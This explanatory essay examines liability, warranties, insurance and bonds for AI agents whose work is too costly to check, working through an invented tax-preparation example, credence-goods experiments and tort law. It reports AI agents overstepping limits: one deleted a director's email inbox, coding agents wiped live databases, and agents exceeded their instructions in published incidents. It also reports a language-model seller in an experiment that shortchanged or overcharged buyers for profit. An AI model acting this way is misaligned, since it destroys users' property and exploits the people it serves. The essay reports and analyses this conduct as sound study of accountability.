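# Who bears the loss when nobody can check an autonomous agent's work

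## What makes an agent's work uncheckable, and where the loss falls

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. Most agents today run on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, which works through the task in steps and uses other software. Businesses use agents for programming, customer service, bookkeeping and tax preparation, and the person who pays for the work often has no practical way to tell whether it is right. Buyers and sellers faced this problem long before AI, and the standard financial tools for handling it are liability rules, warranties, insurance and bonds, which all move the cost of a mistake from one party to another. Whether these tools can substitute for checking the work depends largely on how mistakes are discovered and how many go undiscovered.

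There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a functional one for insurers, under which a system is an agent if it pursues a goal through several steps of reasoning, uses outside tools, tracks its progress through the task, and makes lasting changes to something outside itself. The last condition matters most for losses. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice creates what Zhu calls information risk, since a person still has to act on the advice before anyone loses money. An agent that files the tax return itself creates action risk. The distinction is less clear in practice. Zhu ranks systems that wait for human approval below systems that act alone, but a customer who approves a forty-page return without understanding it hasn't checked it.

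An agent usually involves two companies, a provider and a deployer, though one company can be both. The provider builds or operates the agent and sells its work. The deployer uses the agent for itself or its customers. For example, an accounting firm might buy an agent from a software company and use it to process clients' tax returns.

### When someone notices

Some failures are obvious at once. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Coding agents have also wiped live company databases, as happened in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. The owner knows within minutes that something is gone and has a fair idea of what it was worth. Explaining the failure can still be hard. The trace, a record of the agent's actions and their results, often lacks detail, and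 Li adds that agents do not behave the same way every time, so a rerun may not reproduce the fault.

Other failures take months or years to appear. An agent misreads a rule while preparing a tax return, and the letter from the tax authority arrives eighteen months later. Or it writes a program with a bug that does no harm until a customer enters a date nobody tested. By then the agent may have made the same mistake in thousands of other jobs, and the provider may have gone out of business.

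Some failures are never noticed. If an agent overlooks a deduction and the customer pays $5,000 too much tax, the customer has no reason to doubt the finished return. Other errors have effects that people notice but never connect with the agent. A business that loses a few customers each month because of a badly configured booking system may blame the market. Both kinds of error belong in the same category because neither would lead to a payout under a scheme that covers agent failures.

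A legal deadline can make a loss permanent before anyone discovers the error. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally audits returns from the last three years, going back further when it finds a substantial error. Once the legal time limit has run out, it can neither collect more tax nor allow a refund. A customer who learns in year five about a deduction missed in year one has therefore lost the money.

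The surfacing rate, *q*, is the share of errors that someone eventually notices and traces to the agent. It depends on the agent, and just as much on who looks for errors, how hard they look, and for how long.

### An example: 10,000 tax returns

For example, a company might run an agent that prepares 10,000 tax returns a year and sell the returns directly to the public, which would make the company both provider and deployer. All the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

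| Item (invented figures) | Per return | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price the customer pays | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Returns with an error | 1% | 100 returns |
| Expected loss, at $5,000 an error | $50 | $500,000 |
| Full human check | $80 | $800,000 |
| Part of the loss that surfaces (*q* = 20%) | $10 | $100,000 |
| Part of the loss that never surfaces | $40 | $400,000 |

The product is realistic. Gaetano (2026) reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* that the tax technology company Magnetic has begun selling an agent for nearly all the work on the standard US individual return, with an accuracy guarantee.

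The 1% error rate is lower than the rates found in current tests. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, had nine models each prepare returns for 55 synthetic taxpayers, with some facts available only if the model asked for them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result most often, in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, did best on a stricter measure, getting every key field right in 64.0%. The cases were designed to cover 63 different tax issues, so an ordinary employee's return should be easier, and some of the errors may involve small sums. Even so, the 1% figure applies only to a good agent doing routine work.

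Public records give some idea of how tax errors surface, but no direct estimate of *q*. The IRS's *Compliance presence* describes the main routes: audits, automatic matching of returns against forms from employers and other third parties, and a screen for arithmetical and clerical mistakes. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*, the agency has audited 0.36% of individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023. Matching and arithmetic checks reach more people. The agency closed 987,460 matching cases in the 2025 fiscal year and sent 951,789 notices about mathematical errors on returns for 2024, and it handles about 160 million individual returns a year. These figures give shares of returns, not the share of errors that *q* measures, and the two could differ widely if the agency is good at choosing which returns to check.

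The direction of the error probably matters more than the average. If an agent leaves out a salary, the return won't match the employer's form, and a computer is likely to catch the error. If an agent forgets a deduction, there may be no record that contradicts the return. The IRS closed 497,621 audits of individuals and businesses in fiscal 2025, and 16,158 of them, about 3%, ended in a refund to the taxpayer. So 20% may well be too high for the errors that hurt the customer most directly. The rate also changes with public budgets. Audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, according to inspector general figures in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Fewer of an agent's errors can come to light even if its accuracy stays the same.

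### Uncheckable mostly means too expensive to check

A competent accountant with the customer's documents could understand and check every line of a tax return. In the example, this costs $80 per return and saves an average of $50, even if the accountant catches every error, because only one return in 100 contains a $5,000 error.

From here on, work is uncheckable if checking that it is correct would cost the buyer at least as much as the loss the check would prevent, or if nobody knows how to check it at all. Most cases are of the first kind, like the tax return. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly calls a task economically unverifiable once checking it costs more than the budget for doing so.

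As agents become more accurate, less of their work is worth checking. If a check costs $80 and an error costs $5,000, checking is worth the money only when more than 1.6% of returns are wrong (80 divided by 5,000). An agent that erred on 18% of returns would cause an expected loss of $900 a return, which easily justifies an $80 check. An agent that erred on fewer than 1.6% would be uncheckable in practice, because checking its work would cost more than the errors. Meanwhile, the number of jobs agents do may keep rising, and the total loss with it.

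The definition depends on how much effort a check takes, so work that is easy to check falls outside the problem. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in a formal language. A small program called a proof checker goes through every step, so the reader need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A test suite, a set of automatic trials that a program must pass, does something similar for software, but only for the situations its writers thought of. A proof checker establishes only the statement as written, and someone still has to judge whether that was the statement the customer needed.

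Tax work splits in the same way. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, gave models all the information a return requires and compared their results with the output of a conventional tax engine, the rule-based calculator inside ordinary filing software. The best model at the time got fewer than a third of the returns right, though newer models have surpassed that. The method is still useful. Once the inputs are fixed, a tax engine can recompute the return at almost no cost, but it can't check whether the room a customer claims as a home office is actually used as one.

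Suppose that recomputing each return costs $2 and exposes 30 of the 100 errors. The provider would spend $20,000 a year to prevent $150,000 of losses, which is clearly worthwhile. The remaining 70 errors, mostly mistakes of fact and judgement, carry an expected loss of $35 a return, so the $80 human check is even less worthwhile than before.

Selective checking can prevent some of the loss. DAPLab found that the stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas; Claude Opus 5.5 erred on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its own average rate. If the invented agent had a similar weak spot, with errors on 5.2% of the returns that claim the deduction, the expected loss on each of those returns would be $260, and an accountant should read every one. "Uncheckable" therefore describes a class of tasks at a given price of checking, seldom a whole occupation. But finding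 the weak spots requires a set of answers known to be right. DAPLab based its answers on 3,142 tax rules, and a certified accountant validated each rule and then reviewed all 55 cases.

Human tax preparers pose much the same problem. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014) reports that investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, posed as customers at 19 randomly chosen preparers, and only two calculated the correct refund. The sample was too small to generalize from. MY-CPE's *Mystery shoppers expose a bigger problem in tax preparation* describes a larger exercise in 2025, which sent testers to 53 preparers in six states. They found errors throughout, and in one simple household scenario every return was wrong.

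Economists call such services credence goods because the buyer cannot judge their quality, or whether they were necessary, even after receiving them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the advice to ask a car mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part proves that he replaced something, but a customer who doesn't know about cars can't tell from it whether the car needed the replacement. Similarly, a trace of an agent's work can show that the agent entered a $4,000 deduction for medical expenses without showing whether the customer was entitled to it.

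### Where the loss lands

The agent cannot pay. Li notes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. The loss from an error must fall on a person or organization, and small changes to the error change who bears it.

If the agent misses a deduction, the loss falls on the customer, who overpays by $5,000. If it claims a credit the customer isn't entitled to, the public loses, because the treasury is short of the money until somebody notices. The customer then has to repay it with interest. If the agent lists a child who belongs on a former spouse's return, the former spouse may wait months for a refund, despite never having dealt with the agent or its provider. The former spouse is an outside victim, and no contract between customer and provider was written with them in mind.

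An accounting firm that deploys the agent may have to redo the work without charge, or lose the client. In preliminary guidelines, the IRS has asked tax firms to exercise due diligence on AI outputs (Gaetano, 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*). This puts the duty to check on the deployer but doesn't make checking less expensive. The provider pays only if the law or a contract requires it to, and an insurer pays only if it has sold someone a policy.

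Without any such arrangement, the loss stays with whoever first suffers it. In the example, the customers bear the whole $500,000 loss, so each return costs them $150 on average, but they are aware of only $100 of that. Existing law may help a few of them, though *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the protections murky for consumers whose agents make financial mistakes.

### Four ways to move it

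Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It applies whether or not the parties agreed to it, so it can protect outside victims as well as customers.

A warranty is a seller's contractual promise about its product, with a stated remedy if the promise fails. The provider in the example might promise to reimburse up to $5,000 for any error a customer can document.

With insurance, a company takes on a possible loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. This makes the loss predictable for the buyer, and the insurer must estimate how often agents fail.

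A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that the provider puts up before the work starts and forfeits if someone finds that the work failed. In escrow, a neutral party holds the customer's payment until the job meets conditions that both sides have agreed on.

Warranties, insurance and similar arrangements all create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for the harm. A customer with a generous warranty stops reading a tax return before signing it, and a provider with full insurance has less reason to spend money on testing.

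Adverse selection is the tendency of the worst risks to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell risks apart. Suppose, for simplicity, that every error surfaces, and that an insurer faces two providers of equal size, one with errors on 0.5% of returns and one with errors on 1.5%. Their expected losses are $25 and $75 a return. Because the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges both the average, $50. The careful provider would pay twice its expected loss, so it may well decline. If it does, the insurer is left with the careless provider and loses an average of $25 a return.

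The simplification in that example hides the larger difficulty, which is that none of these devices pays until someone discovers the error. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noticed the same dependence in the research on credence goods, where every model they reviewed assumed either that the customer could verify what the expert had done, or that a liability rule protected the customer and the result could be verified. For 80 of the 100 faulty returns in the example, nobody ever establishes that the result is wrong. Even if the provider accepted full liability, offered a warranty, bought insurance and posted a bond, those 80 customers would still lose a total of $400,000 a year.

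## When paying for errors can replace looking for them

Making a provider pay for its agent's mistakes compensates customers and gives the provider a reason to prevent mistakes, an effect economists call deterrence. Customers who never discover an error can also benefit, since a better agent makes fewer errors on everyone's return. If deterrence worked perfectly, customers would have little reason to check the agent's work, but in practice its strength depends on the surfacing rate.

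### A $15 fix that nobody makes

The company in the earlier example prepares 10,000 tax returns a year and makes a $5,000 error on 1% of them. Suppose it could halve the error rate by having the agent ask each customer more questions, at a cost of $15 a return. The customers' expected loss would fall from $50 to $25 a return. The $25 saving exceeds the $15 cost, so the company should make the change.

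Suppose the provider must pay $5,000 for every error that surfaces. With a surfacing rate of 20%, it expects to pay $10 a return without the fix and $5 with it. The fix costs $15 a return and saves the provider only $5, so the provider doesn't make it, even though it is fully liable and pays every customer who can prove an error.

More generally, let *H* be the harm from an error and *D* the damages the provider pays when an error surfaces. Each error then costs the provider *q* × *D* on average. If damages equal the harm, this is only *q* × *H*, so the provider will make a fix only when it costs less than *q* times the benefit to customers. The $15 fix becomes worthwhile to the provider once *q* passes 60% (15 divided by 25).

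In theory, the remedy is to raise damages to the harm multiplied by 1/*q*, so that *q* × *D* equals *H*. With *q* at 20%, the multiplier is five. The provider then pays $25,000 for each error that surfaces, so the fix saves it $25 a return, and it has as much reason to make the fix as its customers would. Any multiplier above three would be enough for this fix, but only 1/*q* leads the provider to weigh every possible fix correctly.

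Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham had versions of this idea in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker made it prominent in modern economics with his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) applied it to civil cases, where a court may award more than the harm. They argue that the reason to award more is that the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable.

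A multiplier corrects the provider's incentive but leaves most of the victims uncompensated. With the multiplier in place, the agent still makes 50 errors a year, and ten of them are discovered. The provider pays out $250,000, which equals the total loss, but ten customers receive five times what they lost and the other forty receive nothing.

A $25,000 payout also changes how customers behave. Even after the fix, each customer has a 0.5% chance of finding an error, so paying an accountant $80 for a check would bring in $125 on average. Every customer would then order one, at a total cost of $800,000 a year, which is more than the errors originally cost. Giving the customer $5,000 and a public fund the other $20,000 would avoid this.

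The provider can also lower its bill by making errors harder to notice. Halving the surfacing rate saves it as much as halving the error rate. For example, it might give customers a shorter summary that leaves out the agent's assumptions. Customers would gain nothing from that, and larger damages give the provider more reason to do it.

### Nobody knows *q*

To set the multiplier, a court or regulator needs to know how many errors never surfaced, which can't be learned from the record of complaints. They can estimate the number from a random sample. Suppose an accountant checks 1,000 of the 10,000 returns, for $80,000, and finds ten errors. The true number of errors across all the returns could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 180. If 20 errors surfaced that year, *q* is between 11% and 42%, and the right multiplier is between 2.4 and 9.

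Damages based on the average rate at which errors surface can also be wrong for each kind of error. Suppose half the errors are omitted salaries, which surface 38% of the time, and half are missed deductions, which surface 2% of the time. The average is still 20%. With damages of $25,000 for either kind, an omitted salary costs the provider $9,500 on average and a missed deduction only $500, though each does $5,000 of harm. The provider would spend too much on preventing omitted salaries and hardly anything on preventing missed deductions. For the provider's average cost to equal the harm, damages would have to be about 2.6 times the harm for an omitted salary and 50 times for a missed deduction.

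As *q* approaches zero, the multiplier and the damages needed grow without limit. Well before *q* reaches zero, the damages exceed what the provider can pay, and at zero no sum is large enough because nobody ever collects it.

### The payer must have something to lose

A company with too little money to pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this can weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. An injurer with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most it can lose. In Shavell's model, when injurers are liable for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care. Above that level, injurers with more assets take more care.

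The cap on assets is especially damaging when errors rarely surface, because the payment for each one that does must then be large. The table shows what happens if the provider in the example has $1 million to lose in a year and errors occur independently.

| Surfacing rate | Damages needed per surfaced error | Surfaced errors a year, before the fix | What the $15 fix saves the provider, per return |
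|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 100 | $25 |
| 20% | $25,000 | 20 | $25 |
| 1% | $500,000 | 1 | about $21 |
| 0.1% | $5,000,000 | one in ten years | about $5 |

Without the cap, the expected damages would be $500,000 a year in every row. With the cap, at a surfacing rate of 0.1%, the provider loses at most $1 million about once in ten years, and the fix again saves it only $5. If a court raised the damages to $50 million, the cap would keep both the provider's loss and the saving from the fix the same.

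The provider must also still exist when the error is discovered. If half of all providers close before anyone discovers their errors, the expected penalty is half as large. In principle, doubling the damages multiplier would correct the incentive for a provider with a 50% chance of surviving. But a higher multiplier won't deter a provider whose owners already plan to close it, or one that has no money left.

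Shavell found that a different legal rule, negligence, can help. Under it, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care removes the liability. Suppose reasonable care in the example means making the $15 fix. A provider that skips the fix expects to pay *q* × $50 a return, while one that makes it pays only for the fix. The fix is therefore worthwhile once *q* passes 30%, compared with 60% when the provider pays for every surfaced error regardless of care. Someone still has to check whether the provider took care, but inspecting one company's methods may be much easier than inspecting 10,000 returns.

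The companies that most need insurance to make up for missing assets have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne itself. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about its average outcome buys no cover. A government can require companies to have insurance, or a minimum level of assets, before they do business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve safety but can also shut out companies whose work is worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful when it can't.

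Finally, the payer must be able to reduce the errors. An accounting firm that buys its agent from a software company usually can't retrain the agent or change the questions it asks. If the firm has to pay for errors, it can switch to a better agent or demand better terms from the software company. If it can do neither, it will charge its clients more, and the error rate will stay the same.

### A few checks with large penalties

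When errors surface too rarely on their own, someone can check a random sample. Suppose that missed deductions never come to light, and that an independent accountant picks 1% of the returns after filing and checks them thoroughly. The checks cost 80 cents per return prepared. Each error then has a 1% chance of discovery, so the damages must be $500,000 to give the provider the full incentive. With $1 million to lose, the provider would make the $15 fix.

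The fix produces a net gain of $10 a return, so sampling is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Checking 10% of returns would cost $8 a return and reduce the required damages to $50,000. Becker described the same choice in law enforcement, where a government can catch fewer offenders and fine them more heavily.

Checking a sample of returns can be worth it even though, as shown earlier, an $80 check on a single return with an expected loss of $50 is not. The provider doesn't know which returns the accountant will choose, so it has to prepare all of them carefully. The sampled checks therefore mainly affect the returns the accountant doesn't look at.

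Damages can therefore replace most of the checking when a competent checker can recognise an error and the provider can't influence the sample, has enough money to pay, and can improve the agent. Sampling doesn't help with work that nobody knows how to check. It also leaves most victims uncompensated, because customers outside the sample never learn about their missed deductions.

### What happens when sellers are liable

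Laboratory experiments give some evidence on how real people respond to liability. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a market game with 936 students. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller knew which was needed. The buyer earned 10 points minus the price if the treatment solved the problem, and lost the price if it didn't. A buyer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6 points.

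The researchers turned four conditions on or off, giving 16 versions of the game. With liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. With verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they had given. A third condition let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and a fourth let them choose among competing sellers. Standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market fully efficient.

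The table gives the results without competition or reputation. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rule | Trade rate | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
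| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% |

Liability made a large difference and verifiability almost none. Other conditions that people often rely on helped little more than verifiability. In markets with neither liability nor verifiability, trade rose to 63% when buyers could recognise sellers, but sellers still undertreated 56% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. Competition lowered prices and raised trade to 73% but did not improve efficiency. Liability raised the average price from 7.1 to 7.8 points, yet buyers made an average profit of 2.1 points with it. Without it they made 1.0, which was less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

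The software enforced liability by removing the option to undertreat, so no buyer had to notice a failure, prove it or collect any money. The result therefore doesn't show that liability lets buyers do without checking. Suppose sellers could undertreat but had to pay 10 points in compensation whenever someone caught them. Undertreating saves a seller 4 points, so a seller interested only in money would stop once the chance of being caught passed 40%. Below that, ordinary compensation wouldn't be enough to deter that seller.

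Buyers in the game could also tell from their earnings whether the treatment had worked. A car owner whose car still doesn't start can tell too, but a taxpayer with a missed deduction can't. Verifiability only let buyers see which treatment they had received, not whether it was the one they needed, much as a trace shows that an agent entered a deduction. The weak result for verifiability is therefore little evidence about the value of checking whether the work is right. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets because it requires some way to verify the outcome.

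Buyers were less likely to trade again after seeing a failure. In the games without liability, they did so 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% after an insufficient one. An error that stays hidden gives the customer no such reason to leave.

### Language models as sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the game with a language model as the seller. Erlei instructed the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024), to care only about the seller's earnings. Each buyer chose among four sellers only once under each rule, so sellers had no reputation to protect. A separate group of human sellers played the same game for comparison.

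Without liability, the model always gave the cheap treatment, even to buyers who needed the expensive one. With liability, it gave the right treatment but always charged the higher price. Most human sellers charged honestly even when they had no financial reason to.

| Rule | Efficiency: human sellers | Efficiency: AI sellers | Buyers' earnings: human / AI sellers | Sellers' earnings: human / AI sellers |
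|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 37% | 7.4 / 3.6 | 3.2 / 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 8.6 / 5.2 | 3.2 / 4.1 |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 10.1 / 7.6 | 5.2 / 12.4 |

Earnings are averages for a group of four, in points. Efficiency here is total earnings as a share of the maximum, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the earlier experiment.

With no rule in place, 66% of human buyers approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI seller, depending on the data the model had. With liability, 77% or 78% approached the seller, whether it was a human or an AI. In simulated markets where the buyers were also language models, they all bought when there was liability and never otherwise.

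Liability thus closed the gap in efficiency between human and AI sellers, but not the gap in what buyers earned. The division of earnings is the less reliable result, because it depended on the one set of prices the model chose in each condition. When Erlei gave the model data from 300 simulated AI markets, the model charged less under liability, and buyers earned 13.7 points while sellers earned 6.1. Newer models might also behave differently.

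In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal, such as maximizing the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, efficiency rose sharply even without liability or any other rule, and the gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. But buyers knew the displayed goal was real because the experimenter guaranteed it. A customer of a commercial agent would need someone to verify that too.

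The game has the same limitation as the original. Its liability rule bound the AI sellers perfectly, but Erlei notes that enforcement in real markets is imperfect.

### When someone else pays

So far the seller has paid for its own errors. When a third party, such as an insurer or an employer, covers the buyer's loss instead, buyers may take less care, as with any moral hazard, but sellers can also change their behaviour. In a field experiment, the economists Loukas Balafoutas, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter found that taxi drivers cheated more when they learned that someone else would reimburse the passenger. The economists called this second-degree moral hazard, in which the seller expects a buyer with cover to be less vigilant and takes advantage of it.

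Padding a taxi fare is deliberate, whereas most of an agent's errors are not. But a provider can respond to its customers' insurance in a similar way, by spending less on accuracy. Suppose that customers who read their returns discover eight of the 20 errors that surface each year, and that they stop reading once they buy insurance against tax errors. The share of errors that surface then falls from 20% to 12%. If the provider owes ordinary damages, the $15 fix saves it $3 a return instead of $5, and the damages multiplier needed to correct this rises from five to more than eight. The insurance protects the customers who buy it, but it also gives the provider less reason to improve the agent for everyone who uses it.

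This problem is smaller when the provider itself reimburses the customer, because the provider pays for each error that is found, although it still benefits if customers stop looking for errors.

### How much checking a liable provider will pay for

Liability can also lead a provider to check more of its own work. Catalini and colleagues model this as a choice of verification budget, *B*, the most a company is willing to spend on verifying a task. A larger budget raises *s*(*B*), the share of the agent's work that the company can afford to verify. In slightly simplified notation, the company chooses *B* to make the following sum as small as possible:

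*C*(*B*) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − *s*(*B*)) × *N*

Here *C*(*B*) is the total cost of verification, and *N* is the amount of work the agents do. The term τ (tau) stands for alignment, roughly the extent to which the agents' work matches what people intended. The term ℓ, which Catalini and colleagues call the priced liability wedge, is what each unit of unverified bad work costs the company. It includes legal damages, insurance requirements and harm to the company's reputation.

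The best budget satisfies the first-order condition, the point at which a small change in *B* no longer lowers the total:

*C*′(*B*) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × *N* × *s*′(*B*)

The left side is the cost of slightly more verification, and the right side is the liability it avoids. The company keeps adding checks until the two are equal. It therefore verifies more when liability is higher or when its agents do more work, and less when the agents are better aligned. If ℓ falls to zero, the company in the model has no financial reason to verify beyond the minimum.

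In the tax example, *N* is 10,000 returns and 1 − τ is 1%, which gives 100 faulty returns if nobody checks. With ordinary damages and a surfacing rate of 20%, the liability term *q* × *D* is $1,000 per faulty return. The automatic recomputation described earlier, which exposes 30 of the 100 errors, costs $20,000 a year and saves the provider $30,000, so the provider buys it. At a surfacing rate of 10%, it would save only $15,000, so the provider would drop it even though it prevents $150,000 of losses.

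Even a provider that paid for every error wouldn't have a human check all of the agent's work. If liability is set correctly, the provider will pay for the checks that are worth their cost and should skip the rest.

In a related calculation, Catalini and colleagues treat verification partly as a public good, because a company that verifies its agents' work also produces tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use. If each company bears only part of the harm its agents cause, all of them verify too little. The paper contains no estimate of the size of this shortfall, and its equations are deliberately simple, so its results about the direction of effects are more useful than any number one might put into the equations.

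In the model, lawmakers can also raise ℓ by increasing damages, but the result still depends on *q*. Catalini and colleagues recognise that a company may escape most of the cost when harms are diffuse or delayed. If nobody ever finds an error, increasing damages does not raise ℓ for it at all.

### Can a provider take on the risk without checking?

Catalini and colleagues argue that a company can profitably take on the risk of an agent's mistakes only if it can verify the agent's output cheaply. The opposing view is that the provider's promise to pay makes verification unnecessary, because a customer who gets full compensation for every error doesn't care whether the tax return is right. The tax example shows a problem with each view.

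Suppose the provider promises $5,000 for every error a customer can document. At a surfacing rate of 20%, the promise costs it $10 a return. It can raise its price from $100 to $110, check nothing, and make the same profit as before. It needs a rough forecast of claims, which it can base on past claims, and a lower surfacing rate makes the promise cheaper. As a statement about profit, then, the requirement for cheap verification is too strong, because a provider can make a good profit covering errors that customers rarely discover.

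However, the promise is worth much less to customers than it sounds, because it covers only $10 of their $50 expected loss. To compensate them for the other $40, the provider would have to find the errors that customers miss. An $80 human check could find them, but the provider would then correct the return before filing, leaving no loss to compensate. Full protection against hidden errors therefore requires verification, which at current prices costs more than the errors do.

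Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that when AI can produce a persuasive expert report for almost nothing, a polished report is no longer evidence of good work, but a pledge to pay if the work fails can still be informative. The pledge is less informative when fewer errors surface. In the earlier example of adverse selection, if every error surfaced, the same $5,000 promise would cost the careful provider $25 a return and the careless provider $75, so the careless provider would struggle to match it. At a surfacing rate of 20%, the costs are $5 and $15. The difference shrinks from $50 to $10, so the careless provider can make the same promise much more easily.

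Cheaper checking would help with all of this, and another AI system is the obvious candidate to do it. But in Bauer's model, a pledge is harder to sustain when the checker and the agent rely on the same underlying model and share its errors. Mechanical checks don't have this problem, so *Three Ceilings* (2026), which analyses the limits on such pledges, excludes formal proofs, the compiling of programs, and comparison with independent accounts.

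Much of the work in software still falls outside those exceptions. *Three Ceilings* cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which language models failed to write even one valid test for 87% of the software defects examined. The tests caught 47% of the remaining defects, or about 6% of the total, which would call for a damages multiplier of about 16 if nothing else exposed the defects. Coding models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the current rate is probably much higher. A higher rate lowers the damages needed to keep a provider careful, and so the amount of money the provider must have to pay them.

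## Liability law: who must pay when no contract settles it

The calculations so far assumed that a liable provider pays whenever an error surfaces. In court, the person who suffered the loss must prove several things before anyone pays, and most are harder to prove when nobody can judge the agent's work. A contract may settle some of these questions. Where it doesn't, the rules come mainly from tort law, which determines when someone who causes harm must compensate the victim.

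### What a customer has to prove

Most claims for accidental harm are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States, England, Canada and Australia, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss. Suppose the tax agent in the earlier example misses a deduction worth $5,000, and the customer finds out and sues the provider.

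A paying customer can easily establish a duty. An outside victim will find it harder, because American and English courts usually recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage to property. If the agent's mistake delays a former spouse's refund, the former spouse would probably fail to establish a duty, however careless the provider was.

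To prove breach, the customer must show that the provider took less care than a reasonable company would have. An error alone doesn't prove this, because careful preparers make errors too. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By that test, a provider that skips the $15 fix is careless, because the fix would save customers $25 a return. But to make this argument, the customer needs the agent's error rate and the cost and effect of the fix, and the provider holds those figures. The customer can't work out the error rate from one faulty return, which looks the same whether the agent errs on 1% of returns or 10%.

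The provider may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Agents have exceeded their instructions in many published incidents, so a company that uses one should expect this and plan for it. This argument is convincing for deleted files or wrong figures, but whether a new kind of harm was foreseeable would be more open to dispute.

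A customer who proves that the provider was careless can still lose on causation. In most civil cases, claimants must show that what they allege is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. The $15 fix would have prevented 50 of the 100 errors. If nothing shows which 50, each customer can prove only a 50% chance that the fix would have helped, so they all lose. The provider then owes nothing, although its carelessness caused $250,000 of losses. If the fix would have prevented 60 errors, any customer who sued could win, including the 40 whom the fix wouldn't have helped.

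A good trace could distinguish these customers by showing, for example, that the agent never asked about medical bills. Without one, even rerunning the agent with the extra questions might not settle the matter.

Finally, the customer must prove the amount of the loss by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the work had been right. This is simple subtraction for a missed deduction, but for a negotiating strategy or a business plan, someone has to judge what competent work would have achieved, and there may be nobody who can do that.

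### A claim that was easy to prove

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI system had none of these difficulties. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused.

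In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held liable for what its system told a customer.

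Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and anyone could quickly see that it was wrong by comparing it with the airline's own policy page. The customer with the missed deduction has no such page to consult.

A claimant may also be able to bring a claim against the company that supplied the deployer's software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 let a job applicant pursue a claim against a software company whose product screened applicants for employers. The applicant claimed that the company had acted on the employers' behalf, and the court let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was true.

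### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of someone who blasts with dynamite and someone who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for any resulting injuries, even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil would extend strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI.

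Strict liability also applies to defective products, although the claimant must still prove the defect. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

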